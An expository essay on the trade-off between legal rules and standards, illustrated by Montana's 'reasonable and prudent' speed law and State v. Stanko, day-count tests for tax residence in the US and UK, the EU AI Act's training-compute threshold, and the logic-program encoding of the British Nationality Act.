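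The result reverses when the conduct is rare. If people do the act only 1,000 times a year, the rule saves $100,000 a year and takes 20 years to recover its cost, ignoring interest. At 5% interest, those savings are worth $2,000,000 today only if they continue for ever, so even a rule that lasted a century would not quite break even.

Varied conduct has a similar effect. Suppose a rule costs $2,000,000 and saves $3,000,000 over 30,000 acts of a single kind. If the same number of acts fell into ten kinds, each needing a separate provision that costs $400,000, the saving would still be $3,000,000, but the legislature would have to spend $4,000,000. It could instead write one crude provision for all ten kinds, but that provision would be over-inclusive for some and under-inclusive for others. If these errors caused an average of $100 of harm per act, they would cancel the whole saving.

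Korobkin adds that the right answer may change over time. A safety device that is too expensive to require this year may be cheap next year. A standard that requires manufacturers to take cost-justified precautions covers both years, but a rule about the device has to be amended. If the rule in the example goes out of date every five years, at least 4,000 people a year must do the act for each new version to be worth its cost.

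Courts can also make some of the rules that a legislature would otherwise write, since rulings under a standard build up into small rules, as they do with excuses for late filing. In Korobkin's example, once one court has found an unheated flat not "habitable" and a second court has followed it, landlords and judges no longer need to work out whether a flat must have heating. In the break-even example, if precedents had settled the law after the first 5,000 acts, the legislature's rule would have saved only $500,000 by then and little more afterwards, so it might never have recovered its cost.

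All of this assumes that the legislature knows the numbers. In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, Eric Posner lists what it would have to estimate, including the cost of enforcement, the price of legal advice, and the chance of an accident both when people know the law and when they do not. Hearings thorough enough to supply all these figures would also reveal the best rule, so the legislature might as well enact it. If the hearings are narrower, the legislature must first decide whether they are worth their cost. That decision has its own cost, so the legislature would have to decide whether it is worth making, and this regress has no natural end.

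Posner also doubts that the model describes what lawmakers do. Legislatures mostly copy earlier statutes and the common law, and courts derive a rule from past cases when those cases agree. He thinks the regress is especially awkward for a theory about saving effort in making laws, though not a decisive objection to economics. The model is still useful for showing which facts would favour a rule, even though nobody could reliably quantify most of them.

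### Biased judgment and private costs

The cost comparison treats people as rational. Korobkin keeps the comparison but drops that assumption, because psychologists have found regular errors in how people judge their own conduct and other people's. He argues that self-serving bias, hindsight bias and the general limits of human reasoning may affect rules and standards differently.

A driver who is confident in his skill will probably think his speed is reasonable, so a standard of reasonable speed may restrain him less than lawmakers expect. A jury that knows a crash happened may find it hard to believe that the driver's speed ever looked safe. A 65 mph limit leaves little room for either error, because the driver and the jury need only compare the car's speed with the limit. However, limited reasoning could favour a standard if the alternative is a table of limits too complicated for drivers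 to remember.

Korobkin also argues that the form of a law can affect what people believe they are entitled to, and so what they want, as well as how well they learn from it what their community expects. For instance, a number on a sign might lead drivers to regard that speed as acceptable in any weather, while the word "reasonable" might prompt them to consider the road conditions. These objections do not consistently favour rules or standards, but they mean that the savings in the break-even example depend on psychology as well as on lawyers' fees.

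Even a perfectly rational lawmaker may not know how much compliance will cost the people it regulates. In Kaplow's model, anyone willing to pay for this information can get it. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, assume instead that each regulated party knows its own costs and the regulator does not know them. Their main example is the amount of capital that banks must hold. More capital makes the banking system safer, but some banks can raise it cheaply and others cannot. The regulator has to set one requirement for all of them.

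Suppose, with invented figures, that higher capital at one bank is worth $5 million to the public and costs a low-cost bank $2 million and a high-cost bank $10 million. If p is the chance that a bank has low costs, the average cost of a high requirement, in millions of dollars, is 2p + 10(1 − p), which is below 5 only when p is above 0.625. A regulator using a rule has to act on its estimate of p, so if it thinks half of the banks have low costs, it will leave the requirement low, even if most of them could have met a high one for $2 million.

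A regulator using a standard can tell banks to take due care and then watch what they do. If most of them raise their capital, the regulator learns that their costs are probably low and can set the final requirement accordingly. But the banks must guess, so some spend too much, while others spend too little and then pay extra to catch up. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that, other things equal, standards do better when the regulator is very uncertain about costs and when late adjustment is cheap.

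The method can fail if there is only one large bank. Suppose the bank has low costs and could raise capital early for $2 million, but raising it late would cost $6 million. The bank waits. A regulator that wants the best overall result then won't force it to comply, because compliance would now cost more than the $5 million it is worth to the public. The bank has avoided a requirement that would have been worthwhile at the start. A rule prevents this because the regulator moves first, though the model assumes that the regulator will enforce a rule once it has announced one.

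Drivers are more like many small banks, in that no single driver can change a future speed limit by going slowly or quickly today. But a state that measured traffic under a "reasonable speed" law might learn something about how much drivers value their time before it set a numerical limit.

### What it costs to encode a standard

A program runs when a case arrives, but someone must supply its content beforehand. To encode "no faster than is reasonable", a programmer has to decide what speed is reasonable on a wet road, for a heavy lorry, or with a hill ahead. The legislature avoided this research by enacting a standard. Encoding the standard therefore requires the same work as making a rule, though an agency or a software company may now do it.

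In the break-even example, an agency that encoded the standard properly would spend about $2,000,000, and would recover it only if the program handled at least 20,000 acts. The agency could spend $50,000 instead and have a programmer choose a plausible threshold. The program would still return an answer in every case, and it might look no different to anyone using it, but nobody would have done most of the research that makes a rule worth having. (Some writers claim that cheap prediction by machines will end the choice between rules and standards altogether.)

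The cost model supports the arrangement at the park gate, where the program handles the common cases and an official decides the rest. Settling thousands of similar cases in advance is worth the effort, while an unusual case costs less to decide when it arises. An official must still be available, and the courts still bear the back-loaded cost of the cases he decides, but the program no longer needs an answer for every case.

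Kaplow's point about the government study applies here too. If officials always follow the program and the public can see how it works, the law has in practice become a rule. If the agency keeps the program secret, officials can decide cases as easily as under a rule, but citizens have to guess what the law requires, as they do under a standard. If a police force secretly set its cameras to fine anyone above 82 mph, it would treat all drivers alike, but none of them would know when they were breaking the law. American constitutional law requires both consistency and notice, and Montana's speed law provided neither.

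### Montana's return to reasonable speed

Montana enacted its "basic rule" on speed in 1955, which was a standard despite its name. It required drivers to drive in a "careful and prudent manner" and no faster than was "reasonable and proper" in the conditions, taking account of traffic, brakes, weather, the vehicle's weight, the road's gradient, width and surface, and the view ahead. People usually called the law "reasonable and prudent".

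In the 1970s Congress told the states to adopt a limit of 55 mph or lose federal highway money. Montana complied, but it set the fine at $5, payable to the officer at the roadside. The Seattle Times' *With A Roar, Montana Drops Day Speed Limit* (1995) describes drivers who kept a supply of $5 bills above the sun visor. The offence did not go on their driving records. So the law set an exact limit but barely penalised drivers for breaking it.

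Congress repealed the national limit in 1995, and in December Montana returned to the basic rule in the daytime. According to the Hoover Institution, Montana's change applied to passenger vehicles. More than 20 other states raised their limits after the repeal, and four of them, Oklahoma, Wyoming, Nevada and Arizona, chose 75 mph.

Under the cost model, the case for Montana's choice is mixed. Driving is extremely common, which favours a rule, but the right speed varies with weather, road and vehicle, which favours a standard or a very long table of speed limits. A state can also combine the two by setting a numerical maximum and requiring people to drive more slowly in bad conditions. Montana's daytime law had no numerical maximum, so drivers and officers had to judge for themselves how fast was too fast on a good road in good weather.

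### *State v. Stanko*

On 10 March 1996, a highway patrolman named Kenneth Breidenbach followed Rudy Stanko's new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 mph. The road was dry and nearly empty, but it was narrow and hilly, with curves, no shoulders and occasional bumps where frost had lifted the surface. Breidenbach gave Stanko a ticket for driving at an unreasonable speed. He did not say what speed would have been reasonable, and he had no other complaint about Stanko's driving. Stanko, who drove about 50,000 miles a year, testified that he had never had an accident and that his car was in perfect order.

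Two juries convicted Rudy Stanko, one in a local court and one on appeal to a district court. He then argued that the law was invalid, and four of the Montana Supreme Court's seven justices agreed in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998).

They relied on the void-for-vagueness doctrine, under which a criminal law violates due process if it is too unclear. The law must tell ordinary people what it forbids, and it must give police, prosecutors and juries enough guidance to keep them from punishing whomever they like. The United States Supreme Court had called the second requirement the more important. Lawyers use "vague" here in a broader sense than philosophers do. Nearly every word has a few borderline cases, and a court does not strike down a statute for that alone.

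At the hearing, a justice asked the state's Attorney General how fast someone could lawfully drive a new car on a clear, dry day with little traffic. He replied that it depended on the place, the officer's discretion and the driver's judgment. The state had given the roughly 190 officers on the road no specific guidelines about when a speed became unlawful. When the justice suggested that a driver wouldn't know what speed was lawful, the Attorney General agreed, but said the statute offered "a lot of good guidance".

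The majority thought the list of conditions was not enough, because the statute did not indicate how much weight each should have. Korobkin puts laws of this type on the standard side of his spectrum for the same reason. A programmer would run into the problem immediately:

```
unlawful(speed) IF speed > reasonable(traffic, brakes, weight,
                                      gradient, width, surface, view)
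```

The statute lists the inputs to the function `reasonable` but does not define the function. According to the majority, finding a reasonable speed on Stanko's road would have required calculating sight distances and stopping distances, which highway engineers normally do before they put up a sign. Neither ordinary drivers nor patrolmen were qualified to do this.

Part of that calculation is easy to write down. A car travelling at speed v covers a distance d before it stops, where

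d = v × t + v² / (2 × b)

Here t is the driver's reaction time and b is the car's deceleration when braking. If we assume a dry road, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, Stanko needed about 530 feet to stop from 85 mph. The court noted that the view ahead was clear for at least 249 to 374 feet, because Breidenbach had followed Stanko at that distance without losing sight of him.

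Suppose a driver could see only 374 feet ahead in some places. If he must be able to stop within that distance, he could drive at about 68 mph. If the program allows 2.5 seconds to react, that speed falls to 58 mph, and if it allows one second, it rises to 74 mph. Somebody has to choose the reaction time and how much risk to accept from a tractor just over a hill, because the legislature left those choices out and the formula does not supply them.

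The dissenting justices raised two objections. Chief Justice Turnage pointed out that people had driven under the same words for 43 years, apparently without trouble understanding them. His point is weakened by the fact that for about half of that period the federal limit had also given drivers a number. Justice Regnier, joined by Justice Gray, argued that Stanko had no right to bring the challenge, because a person whose conduct a law plainly forbids cannot challenge it on the ground that it would be unclear for someone else. Regnier thought 85 mph was plainly unreasonable on a narrow road with steep hills, where farm vehicles might appear without warning.

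In Hart's terms, the dissenters placed Stanko's driving in the core of "unreasonable speed" and the majority placed it in the penumbra. Ordinary people on the two juries could reach a verdict under the statute, but that does not mean a driver could have predicted it. Only three of the seven justices considered the case clear, even after reading the evidence at leisure, which is perhaps the best sign that it was not clear to a driver choosing his speed.

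The court's decision covered only punishment for speed alone. The state could still prosecute drivers who lost control or endangered others for reckless or careless driving, though those offences are also standards with no numerical limit. The justices did not fully explain why drivers need more notice about speed than about carelessness, and the same vagueness seems acceptable in the civil law of negligence.

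The decision also limits how far a legislature can follow the economists. In the break-even example, the benefit of clear notice is a saving on legal advice, and a legislature may give up that benefit if writing the rule costs too much. The Montana court treated notice as something the state owed anyone it wanted to punish. A criminal law that gave no notice would therefore be invalid, even if it governed rare conduct and a rule would have been very expensive to write.

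### Speeds, deaths and enforcement

Deaths on Montana's roads fell and then rose after the state returned to the basic rule, according to figures in The Christian Science Monitor's *Montanans may put on the brakes, after all*.

| Year | Daytime law for cars | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **1995** | numerical limit until December | 215 |
| **1996** | basic rule | 198 |
| **1997** | basic rule | 261 |
| **1998** | basic rule until 23 December | at least 223 |

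A reader could conclude from the 1996 deaths alone that dropping the numerical limit saved lives, and from the 1997 deaths alone that it killed people. The law was the same in both years, so the change in the statute alone cannot explain the difference, although drivers may have needed time to adjust to having no numerical limit. Over the three years under the standard, deaths averaged at least 227 a year, about 6% more than in 1995.

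A rise of that size could easily be chance. If fatal crashes were independent and killed one person each, the total in a state with about 215 deaths a year would typically vary by about 15 either way (the square root of 215), even if the law and the traffic stayed the same. The jump from 198 to 261 is harder to attribute to chance, but one bad year is weak evidence about a law that lasted three years, and a single year is also a poor baseline.

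The totals are also hard to compare because they include deaths at night and deaths in vehicles that the daytime change did not affect, and because they are not adjusted for how far people drove. A highway patrol official told The Christian Science Monitor that tourists from the United States and Canada were changing their holiday routes to drive through Montana, which they presumably would not have done if every state had dropped its limit. Comparing Montana with the rest of the country does not help much, because so many other states were raising their own limits. And since the old penalty was $5, removing the numerical limit may have changed driving less than it would have in a state that enforced its limit seriously.

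A Montana State University study found no major correlation between rising speeds and either road deaths or accidents per mile driven. The Monitor's source for this finding was a researcher at a libertarian institute who opposed speed limits, and safety campaigners disputed the conclusion. There were so few years to study that the lack of a clear correlation does not show that speed made no difference.

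The evidence that a standard makes people think harder about how they drive is only anecdotal. Reason's *I Can't Drive 65* quotes the writer Walter Kirn, a Montanan who said he drove more consciously when the law required him to use his judgment. After the state adopted a limit of 75, he treated that speed as a minimum, even at night or in the rain. This fits Korobkin's suggestion that the form of a law affects what people think is expected of them, but it is one driver's recollection of his own habits.

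The effect on enforcement is easier to see. According to the radio station KMON, many drivers who received tickets argued in court that they had been reasonable because they had good cars and drove extremely well. Their confidence looks very much like self-serving bias, and most of these arguments would have been irrelevant under a numerical limit. Stanko's ticket led to two jury trials and a hearing before the state's highest court. Court cases like these are part of the cost of a standard, which leaves the question of what is reasonable to be settled after the fact.

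The legislature replaced the standard with a 75 mph limit on interstate highways, which KMON dates from May 1999. Until then, the state could not punish drivers under the basic rule for speed alone. Brown (2015), in *The Legendary Montanabahn*, attributes the end of the old law more to its vagueness and the nuisance it caused than to safety. He wrote as the Montana House endorsed a bill to raise the interstate limit to 80 mph and increase speeding fines. STLE's *Reasonable and Prudent* confirms that the limit rose to 80 mph that year.

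## Numerical thresholds for tax residence and AI training compute

A numerical speed limit suits a computer because the program needs only one fact, the car's speed. Tax residence can work similarly. A country usually taxes residents on their worldwide income and non-residents only on income that arises there, so it needs a way to tell who is a resident. Many countries do this partly by counting the days a person spends there. Day counts are among the easiest legal norms to program, but taxpayers still go to court over them, mostly because of the exceptions.

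### The American substantial presence test

The United States applies this test to people who are not citizens. Let a be the number of days someone spends in the country this year, b the number last year and c the number the year before. The person meets the test if

a ≥ 31 and a + b/3 + c/6 ≥ 183

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gives the weights. Greenback Tax Services' *Substantial Presence Test* adds the 31-day minimum, citing the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

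| Days this year, last year, year before | Weighted total | Test met? |
|---|---|---|
| **120, 120, 120** | 120 + 40 + 20 = 180 | no |
| **122, 122, 121** | 122 + 40.67 + 20.17 = 182.83 | no |
| **122, 122, 122** | 122 + 40.67 + 20.33 = 183 | yes |
| **30, 365, 365** | 30 + 121.67 + 60.83 = 212.5 | no, fewer than 31 days this year |

The regulation does not round fractions of a day, so the person in the second row falls short of the 183-day threshold by a sixth of a day. A program that stores thirds as decimals could wrongly calculate a total slightly below 183 for someone with exactly 183 days. Multiplying both sides of the condition by six avoids this error, because 6a + 2b + c ≥ 1,098 uses only whole numbers.

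The last row shows the effect of the 31-day minimum. Without it, someone who had lived in the United States for two full years and then left would meet the test again by returning for a single day.

People can leave some days out of the count if they file a form on time, such as days they spent in the country as certain kinds of student or because of a medical condition that arose while they were there. The exception for late filers is a standard. According to the IRS's *Substantial presence test*, they can still exclude the days by showing that they took reasonable actions to learn of the requirement and significant steps to comply.

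The closer connection exception is much larger. JD Supra's *The Closer-Connection Exception* gives three conditions. The person must have spent fewer than 183 days in the United States during the year, have a tax home (roughly, a main place of work) in a foreign country, and have a closer connection to that country than to the United States. The first condition is another count. The last requires an official to weigh factors such as where the person's home, family and belongings are, and no formula gives their weights. The Montana court found the same gap in the state's list of driving conditions.

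The exception matters only to people who meet the test with fewer than 183 days of presence in the current year, including anyone who spends 122 days there every year. Except where excluded days are in question, a program can send these people to an official and classify everyone else by arithmetic. The programmer at the park gate had to decide which objects were clearly vehicles, whereas the tax law specifies, to the day, which cases may need judgment.

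### Midnights in the United Kingdom

Until 2013 the United Kingdom had no comparable test. Case law determined who was resident, and people relied on booklets from the tax authority, now HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). One booklet said that days spent in the country because of exceptional circumstances beyond a person's control, such as a relative's illness, would not normally count, but it did not explain when they would. The government wanted a definition that was "transparent, objective and simple to use", as the Upper Tribunal's *The Commissioners for HMRC v A Tax Payer* (2023) records, and Parliament enacted the Statutory Residence Test in Schedule 45 to the Finance Act 2013.

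The test has several stages. Some people are automatically resident, for example because they spend 183 days in the country, and others are automatically non-resident. For those in between, the answer depends on days and on "ties" to the country, such as a resident husband or wife, available accommodation, or more than 90 days there in either of the two previous years. The more ties someone has, the fewer days it takes. For a person who was resident in at least one of the previous three tax years, the scale is:

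| Days in the UK | Ties that make the person resident |
|---|---|
| **16 to 45** | 4 |
| **46 to 90** | 3 |
| **91 to 120** | 2 |
| **121 to 182** | 1 |

Under the British test, a day counts if the person is in the country at midnight at the end of it. Under the American test, any part of a day generally counts. Someone who flew in for lunch and left that evening would use up one day under the American test and none under the British one.

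Paragraph 22 of the schedule has two main exceptions. Passengers in transit may ignore a midnight in the country if they leave the next day and do little that is unrelated to their journey. Anyone may ignore a midnight when exceptional circumstances beyond their control prevented them from leaving, provided they meant to leave as soon as they could. Parliament gave examples of circumstances that "may" be exceptional, including war, natural disaster and sudden or life-threatening illness, and capped this second allowance at 60 days a year.

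```
counts(day) IF  in_UK_at_midnight(day)
            AND NOT in_transit(day)
            AND NOT exceptional(day)
```

Flight records will nearly always supply the first input. The third has kept three courts busy.

### *A Taxpayer v HMRC*

On 4 April 2015 a woman whose name the courts have withheld moved from England to Ireland. Over the next year she received about £8 million in dividends on shares that her husband had transferred to her. Because she had three ties to the United Kingdom and had recently been resident there, she could spend no more than 45 midnights in the country and remain non-resident. She spent 50, and HMRC claimed £3,142,550.58 in tax. The whole claim depended on the forty-sixth midnight, because the test has no intermediate result for someone slightly over the limit.

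The dispute concerned six nights, two in December 2015 and four in February 2016, of which the taxpayer needed to exclude five. She said she had come to look after her twin sister, who suffered from alcoholism and depression and had threatened suicide. The First-tier Tribunal, in *A Taxpayer v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2022), disbelieved her about the threat. She had not sought psychiatric help for her sister, and on the afternoon she arrived in February she had gone to a restaurant and an optician. The judges accepted that she had found the house filthy and her sister too drunk to look after two children, aged 11 and 13.

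The First-tier Tribunal ruled for the taxpayer. It held that her sister's alcoholism was not exceptional on its own, because alcoholism is common, but that the additional need to care for the children made the circumstances exceptional. It also held that conscience or moral duty can "prevent" a person from leaving, as a physical obstacle can.

HMRC appealed, and in July 2023 the Upper Tribunal reversed the decision. It noted that HMRC's old booklets had not made it a general condition that circumstances prevent someone from leaving. Parliament had added that condition, so it had to mean something. The judges relied on a Supreme Court insurance case to read "prevent" as stopping something or making it impossible, not just making it difficult. They also thought that a sense of duty towards a relative is an ordinary part of family life and cannot turn common misfortunes into exceptional ones.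 On this view, someone who had used up her days and came back to sit with a dying relative would become resident.

The Upper Tribunal also criticised the evidence. A taxpayer has to satisfy every condition for each night she wants to exclude, but this taxpayer could barely remember what she had done on any of those nights. Nobody had explained why she could not have arranged cleaners from Dublin, or what had changed by the day she left.

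She appealed in turn. On 13 February 2025 (Tax Journal, *A Taxpayer v HMRC*), the Court of Appeal unanimously decided that she had not been resident. According to RPC's *Court allows taxpayer's appeal and agrees the "exceptional circumstances" exemption was satisfied* (2025), the court held that a tribunal must consider all the circumstances together, including the moral obligation that a relative's illness creates, and that a sufficiently compelling obligation can prevent someone from leaving. The accountants' institute ICAEW (2025) reports that the judges compared her duty to her family with a broken leg, which would have been no more effective at keeping her in the country.

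Both sides in this litigation agreed on 50 midnights and a limit of 45, and a program would have reproduced that part of the law perfectly. But if a clerk had to enter whether each night was exceptional, the program would have depended on the same judgment that divided the courts. In 2023, a programmer might have tried to avoid this by following the Upper Tribunal and accepting only physical or legal obstacles. The program would have matched the leading decision for about eighteen months and then given wrong answers, including for earlier tax years.

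The Upper Tribunal had treated whether given facts are exceptional as a question of law, so an appeal court could correct the answer. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Macfarlanes' *Statutory Residence Test* interprets the judgment as giving the tribunal that hears the evidence a central role in deciding whether facts are exceptional. Tax Journal adds that the judges called the original finding a "generous conclusion in her favour" but let it stand because there was some evidence for it.

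Two tribunals could therefore reach opposite results on very similar facts, and an appeal court could uphold both. Rulings on particular families will probably produce narrow rules more slowly than the rulings on unheated flats did. Many of these cases may have no settled answer for a program to give, even after a court has considered similar facts.

*Michael Parker v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), a First-tier Tribunal case, concerned an engineer who worked in the Kurdistan region of Iraq. He had spent 100 midnights in the United Kingdom and needed to get below 91. HMRC excluded seven because of Covid but refused to exclude four others. He had slept at a Heathrow hotel between flights on three of those four. HMRC accepted that he would have been a passenger in transit if he had held a single ticket from, say, Iraq to Naples, but argued that with separate tickets each journey ended at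 Heathrow. It relied on a 2009 case about a hot-air balloon flight for the meaning of "passenger". The judges found the distinction between tickets arbitrary and excluded the three nights.

Storm Jorge caused the fourth night by closing Dublin Airport while Parker was on a plane at Heathrow. The tribunal excluded that night too. According to Mondaq, he did not have to abandon his checked luggage and try a speculative route to show that he meant to leave as soon as he could. HMRC had sought £64,945.65 from him in a dispute over a few nights, although everyone agreed where he had slept.

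### Planning around a known number

When the anonymous taxpayer flew to England on 18 December 2015, she knew that she had already used 44 of her 45 days. The accountants KPMG had explained the test to her before she moved. This was proper, since the test was meant to let people plan around it. But people who know the limit also know how much they can do without consequences. Someone can spend 121 days in the United States every year without ever meeting the American test.

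Other plans are harder to accept. Suppose a man with a private jet spends his days in London, flies to Dublin at ten every night and lands back in London at two in the morning. He is in the country for twenty hours a day but never at midnight. The drafters of Schedule 45 foresaw something like this. If someone has at least three ties and was resident in one of the previous three years, days on which he leaves before midnight start to count once he has had more than 30 of them in a year. This rule adds new thresholds, so the man still has 30 days that don't count, and the rule doesn't apply to someone with only two ties.

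The same Finance Act introduced the general anti-abuse rule, which is a standard despite its name, as Montana's "basic rule" was. It applies to arrangements that have a tax advantage as one of their main purposes. HMRC can cancel the advantage if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action, given all the circumstances. These include whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, whether the result fits the policy behind the tax provisions, and whether the taxpayer is exploiting a shortcoming in them. Leaving for good on day 45 would presumably be acceptable, because the statute offers that choice. The nightly flights to Dublin look contrived, but a tribunal would have to decide whether they are abusive.

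David Weisbach, a professor of tax law at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known argument for such standards in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). He starts from Kaplow's point that a detailed rule for rare conduct is seldom worth writing. In most areas of law, a legislature can therefore accept a simple rule that gives poor results in rare cases. Tax is different because people choose their transactions partly for how they are taxed. Once advisers notice that a rule taxes an unusual arrangement too lightly, they sell the arrangement to clients, and it is no longer rare.

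Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people a year happen to use an arrangement that saves each of them £50,000. The government loses £500,000 a year, which it may decide to ignore. If advisers then sell the arrangement to a thousand people, the loss rises to £50 million, and Parliament has to write a new provision, which the advisers will study in turn. Now suppose that advisers charge £10,000 and that HMRC has an 85% chance of defeating the arrangement under an anti-abuse standard. The expected saving falls to 0.15 × £50,000 = £7,500, which is less than the fee, so someone who considers only the money won't buy it. The standard therefore lets Parliament keep the simple rule, possibly without HMRC bringing a single case.

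The usual objection is that this protection removes the certainty that made rules attractive. If officials may set aside the result of a rule whenever they find an arrangement unreasonable, every answer under the rule is provisional, and a person with unusual but innocent affairs must pay for advice that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Officials also gain discretion, which the writers Kennedy discusses wanted rules to restrain. Parliament partly met this objection by requiring HMRC to show that the arrangement is abusive. Showing that it was unreasonable is not enough, because the taxpayer is safe if a reasonable person could consider it reasonable.

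That still leaves some cases in doubt, but most of the people affected have deliberately put themselves in that position. A man who flies to Dublin every night can make his tax position certain by stopping. The reply is stronger against a standard that is broadly drafted or that officials use against ordinary tax planning.

An anti-abuse standard is awkward to encode because a successful scheme satisfies every condition in the program. With `exceptional(day)`, the programmer at least knows where judgment is needed. The man with the jet answers every question on the form truthfully, and the software classifies him as non-resident without flagging the case. A tax authority could have the program report odd patterns, such as forty departures shortly before midnight, but planners who learned which patterns it reported would avoid them.

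### Training compute in the EU AI Act

Counting days also works well because a year stays the same length. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a number to measure AI capability, which changes much faster. The Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a class that depends mainly on whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". Capability is hard to measure, so Article 51 uses training compute as a proxy and presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication).

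Developers often estimate this figure with a rule of thumb,

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it needs 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over.

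The comparison is simple, but somebody has to decide which computation counts as training. Under the Act's preamble, it includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data before release. If the developer of the smaller run had also used 2 × 10²⁴ operations to generate training text, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would apply.

A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission under Article 52, but it may argue that the model is an exception because its particular characteristics mean that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument. Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. An annex lists criteria for this decision, including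 the model's size, benchmark results and number of users.

A program can therefore work out whether the presumption applies, but not how the Commission will finally classify a model. The threshold mostly determines whether the provider or the Commission has to argue first. Developers also have less to gain from stopping just short of it, because a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations may still be designated, whereas a taxpayer who leaves after 45 midnights has normally settled the question for that year. Weisbach wanted standards to protect rules in much this way, although here the standard can also help the provider.

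The threshold has aged quickly. More efficient methods can produce a capable model with less computation, so the threshold misses some models it was meant to cover. Chips have also improved and budgets have grown, so training runs that were once exceptional have become common, and the threshold now covers models that are no longer near the frontier. The changing price of Korobkin's safety device raised the same problem. The European legislature anticipated this and let the Commission amend the threshold by a delegated act, which is much quicker than passing a new law.

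The Commission has been slow to use that power. In July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply, it published guidelines to help providers of systemic-risk models comply. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) says the guidelines were partly a response to companies' complaints about the burden. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that many people by then thought the threshold out of date. France and Germany wanted a higher one, which would spare their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism, presumably one easier to use than the exceptional route in Article 52. The Commission planned to brief governments that September.

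By the following April it had still not committed to a change, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. He expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months, just as the rules were due to become enforceable in August 2026. A higher threshold would suit the technology better for a while, but developers plan large training runs well in advance, and each revision makes it harder for them to know which threshold will apply when a run ends.

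## The British Nationality Act as a computer program

Day counts and compute thresholds take up only a few provisions each, but a whole statute usually mixes such provisions with standards, and anyone programming it has to deal with both. Under the British Nationality Act 1981, whether someone is British at birth depends mostly on dates and places, but people who apply to become British are also judged partly on whether they are of good character. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how a group at Imperial College London translated most of the Act into logic. *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming* (Tiscornia, 1995) describes this as one of the first and best-known projects of its kind.

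### Translating the Act

The group, which included the logician Robert Kowalski, wanted to find out whether a simple form of logic could express legislation. The Act suited the experiment because it was fairly self-contained. It had come into force on 1 January 1983, so it had no body of case law when the work began that summer. It was also controversial because it created several new classes of citizenship, and the group hoped a formal version would clarify some of the arguments.

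They wrote the Act in the logic behind Prolog, a programming language in which each rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions. Logicians call such rules Horn clauses. Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. In simplified notation:

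```
acquires_citizenship(x, date, s1_1) IF  born_in_uk(x)
                                    AND born_on(x, date)
                                    AND date >= 1_January_1983
                                    AND qualifying_parent(x, date)

qualifying_parent(x, date) IF parent(z, x) AND british_citizen(z, date)
qualifying_parent(x, date) IF parent(z, x) AND settled_in_uk(z, date)
```

Suppose a user asks whether a boy called Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. Prolog starts from that conclusion and works back to its conditions, prompting the user for any information the rules do not supply. The user enters that Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, which satisfies the first three conditions, and that his father is William. The program must then establish William's status on the day Peter was born. William was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies on 31 December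 1982, with the right to live in the country, so section 11 made him a British citizen the next day. Peter therefore acquired citizenship at birth. The program also checks that Peter is alive and has not renounced or lost his citizenship before confirming that he is British. At any point the user can type "why" to see the reason for a question, or "how" to see the steps behind an answer.

One of these inputs, whether William had the right to live in the country, was a legal conclusion and less simple than a date of birth. It depended on an earlier statute, the Immigration Act 1971, which the group had not yet translated, so the user had to supply the answer by typing "yes". Sergot and colleagues suggest that an expert or another program could answer such questions.

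The group repeatedly had to rewrite earlier rules when it reached later sections of the Act. Section 1(3) applies only to people who are not already citizens under the first two subsections, so the program had to record both that a person was a citizen and how they had become one. Under section 50, a man counted as the father only of his legitimate children. But section 47 made a child legitimate if the parents married after the birth, so a man could become the child's father under the Act years later. The group had to replace "z is a parent of x" with "z is a parent of x on a given date" in every rule that used it.

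Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. The pages she left out mostly concerned amendments to other Acts, repeals, offences, and decisions left to the discretion of the Secretary of State, the minister in charge. The group estimated that the complete version contained about 500 rules. Roughly 150 of them, on acquiring citizenship, were running on a microcomputer by December.

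### Abandoned infants

The group handled exceptions with little trouble at first. Prolog treats "not Q" as true when every attempt to prove Q has failed, a rule called negation as failure. If the program cannot show that an exception applies to William, it assumes that none does. This is a reasonable way to read a statute that lists its exceptions, and it was one of the options open to the programmer at the park gate.

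Section 1(2), which concerns newborn infants found abandoned in the United Kingdom, was harder. Unless someone shows the contrary, the law treats such an infant as having been born there after the Act took effect, to a parent who was a citizen or settled. So the program must conclude that the infant is a citizen unless it can prove that the infant was *not* born to a qualifying parent. The two negations in that condition, "unless" and "not", have to work differently.

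Suppose the program handles both negations by failure, treating a statement as false whenever it cannot prove it. If nobody knows who an infant's parents are, the program cannot prove that either of them qualifies. It concludes that neither does, treats this as proof of the contrary, and refuses citizenship to the child the provision was meant to protect. The group fixed this by letting the program conclude that an infant has no qualifying parent only after someone has identified both parents and established that neither qualifies.

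| What is known about the parents | Result under the Act | Both negations by failure | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | citizen | not a citizen | citizen |
| **One identified, who does not qualify** | citizen | not a citizen | citizen |
| **One identified, who qualifies** | citizen | citizen | citizen |
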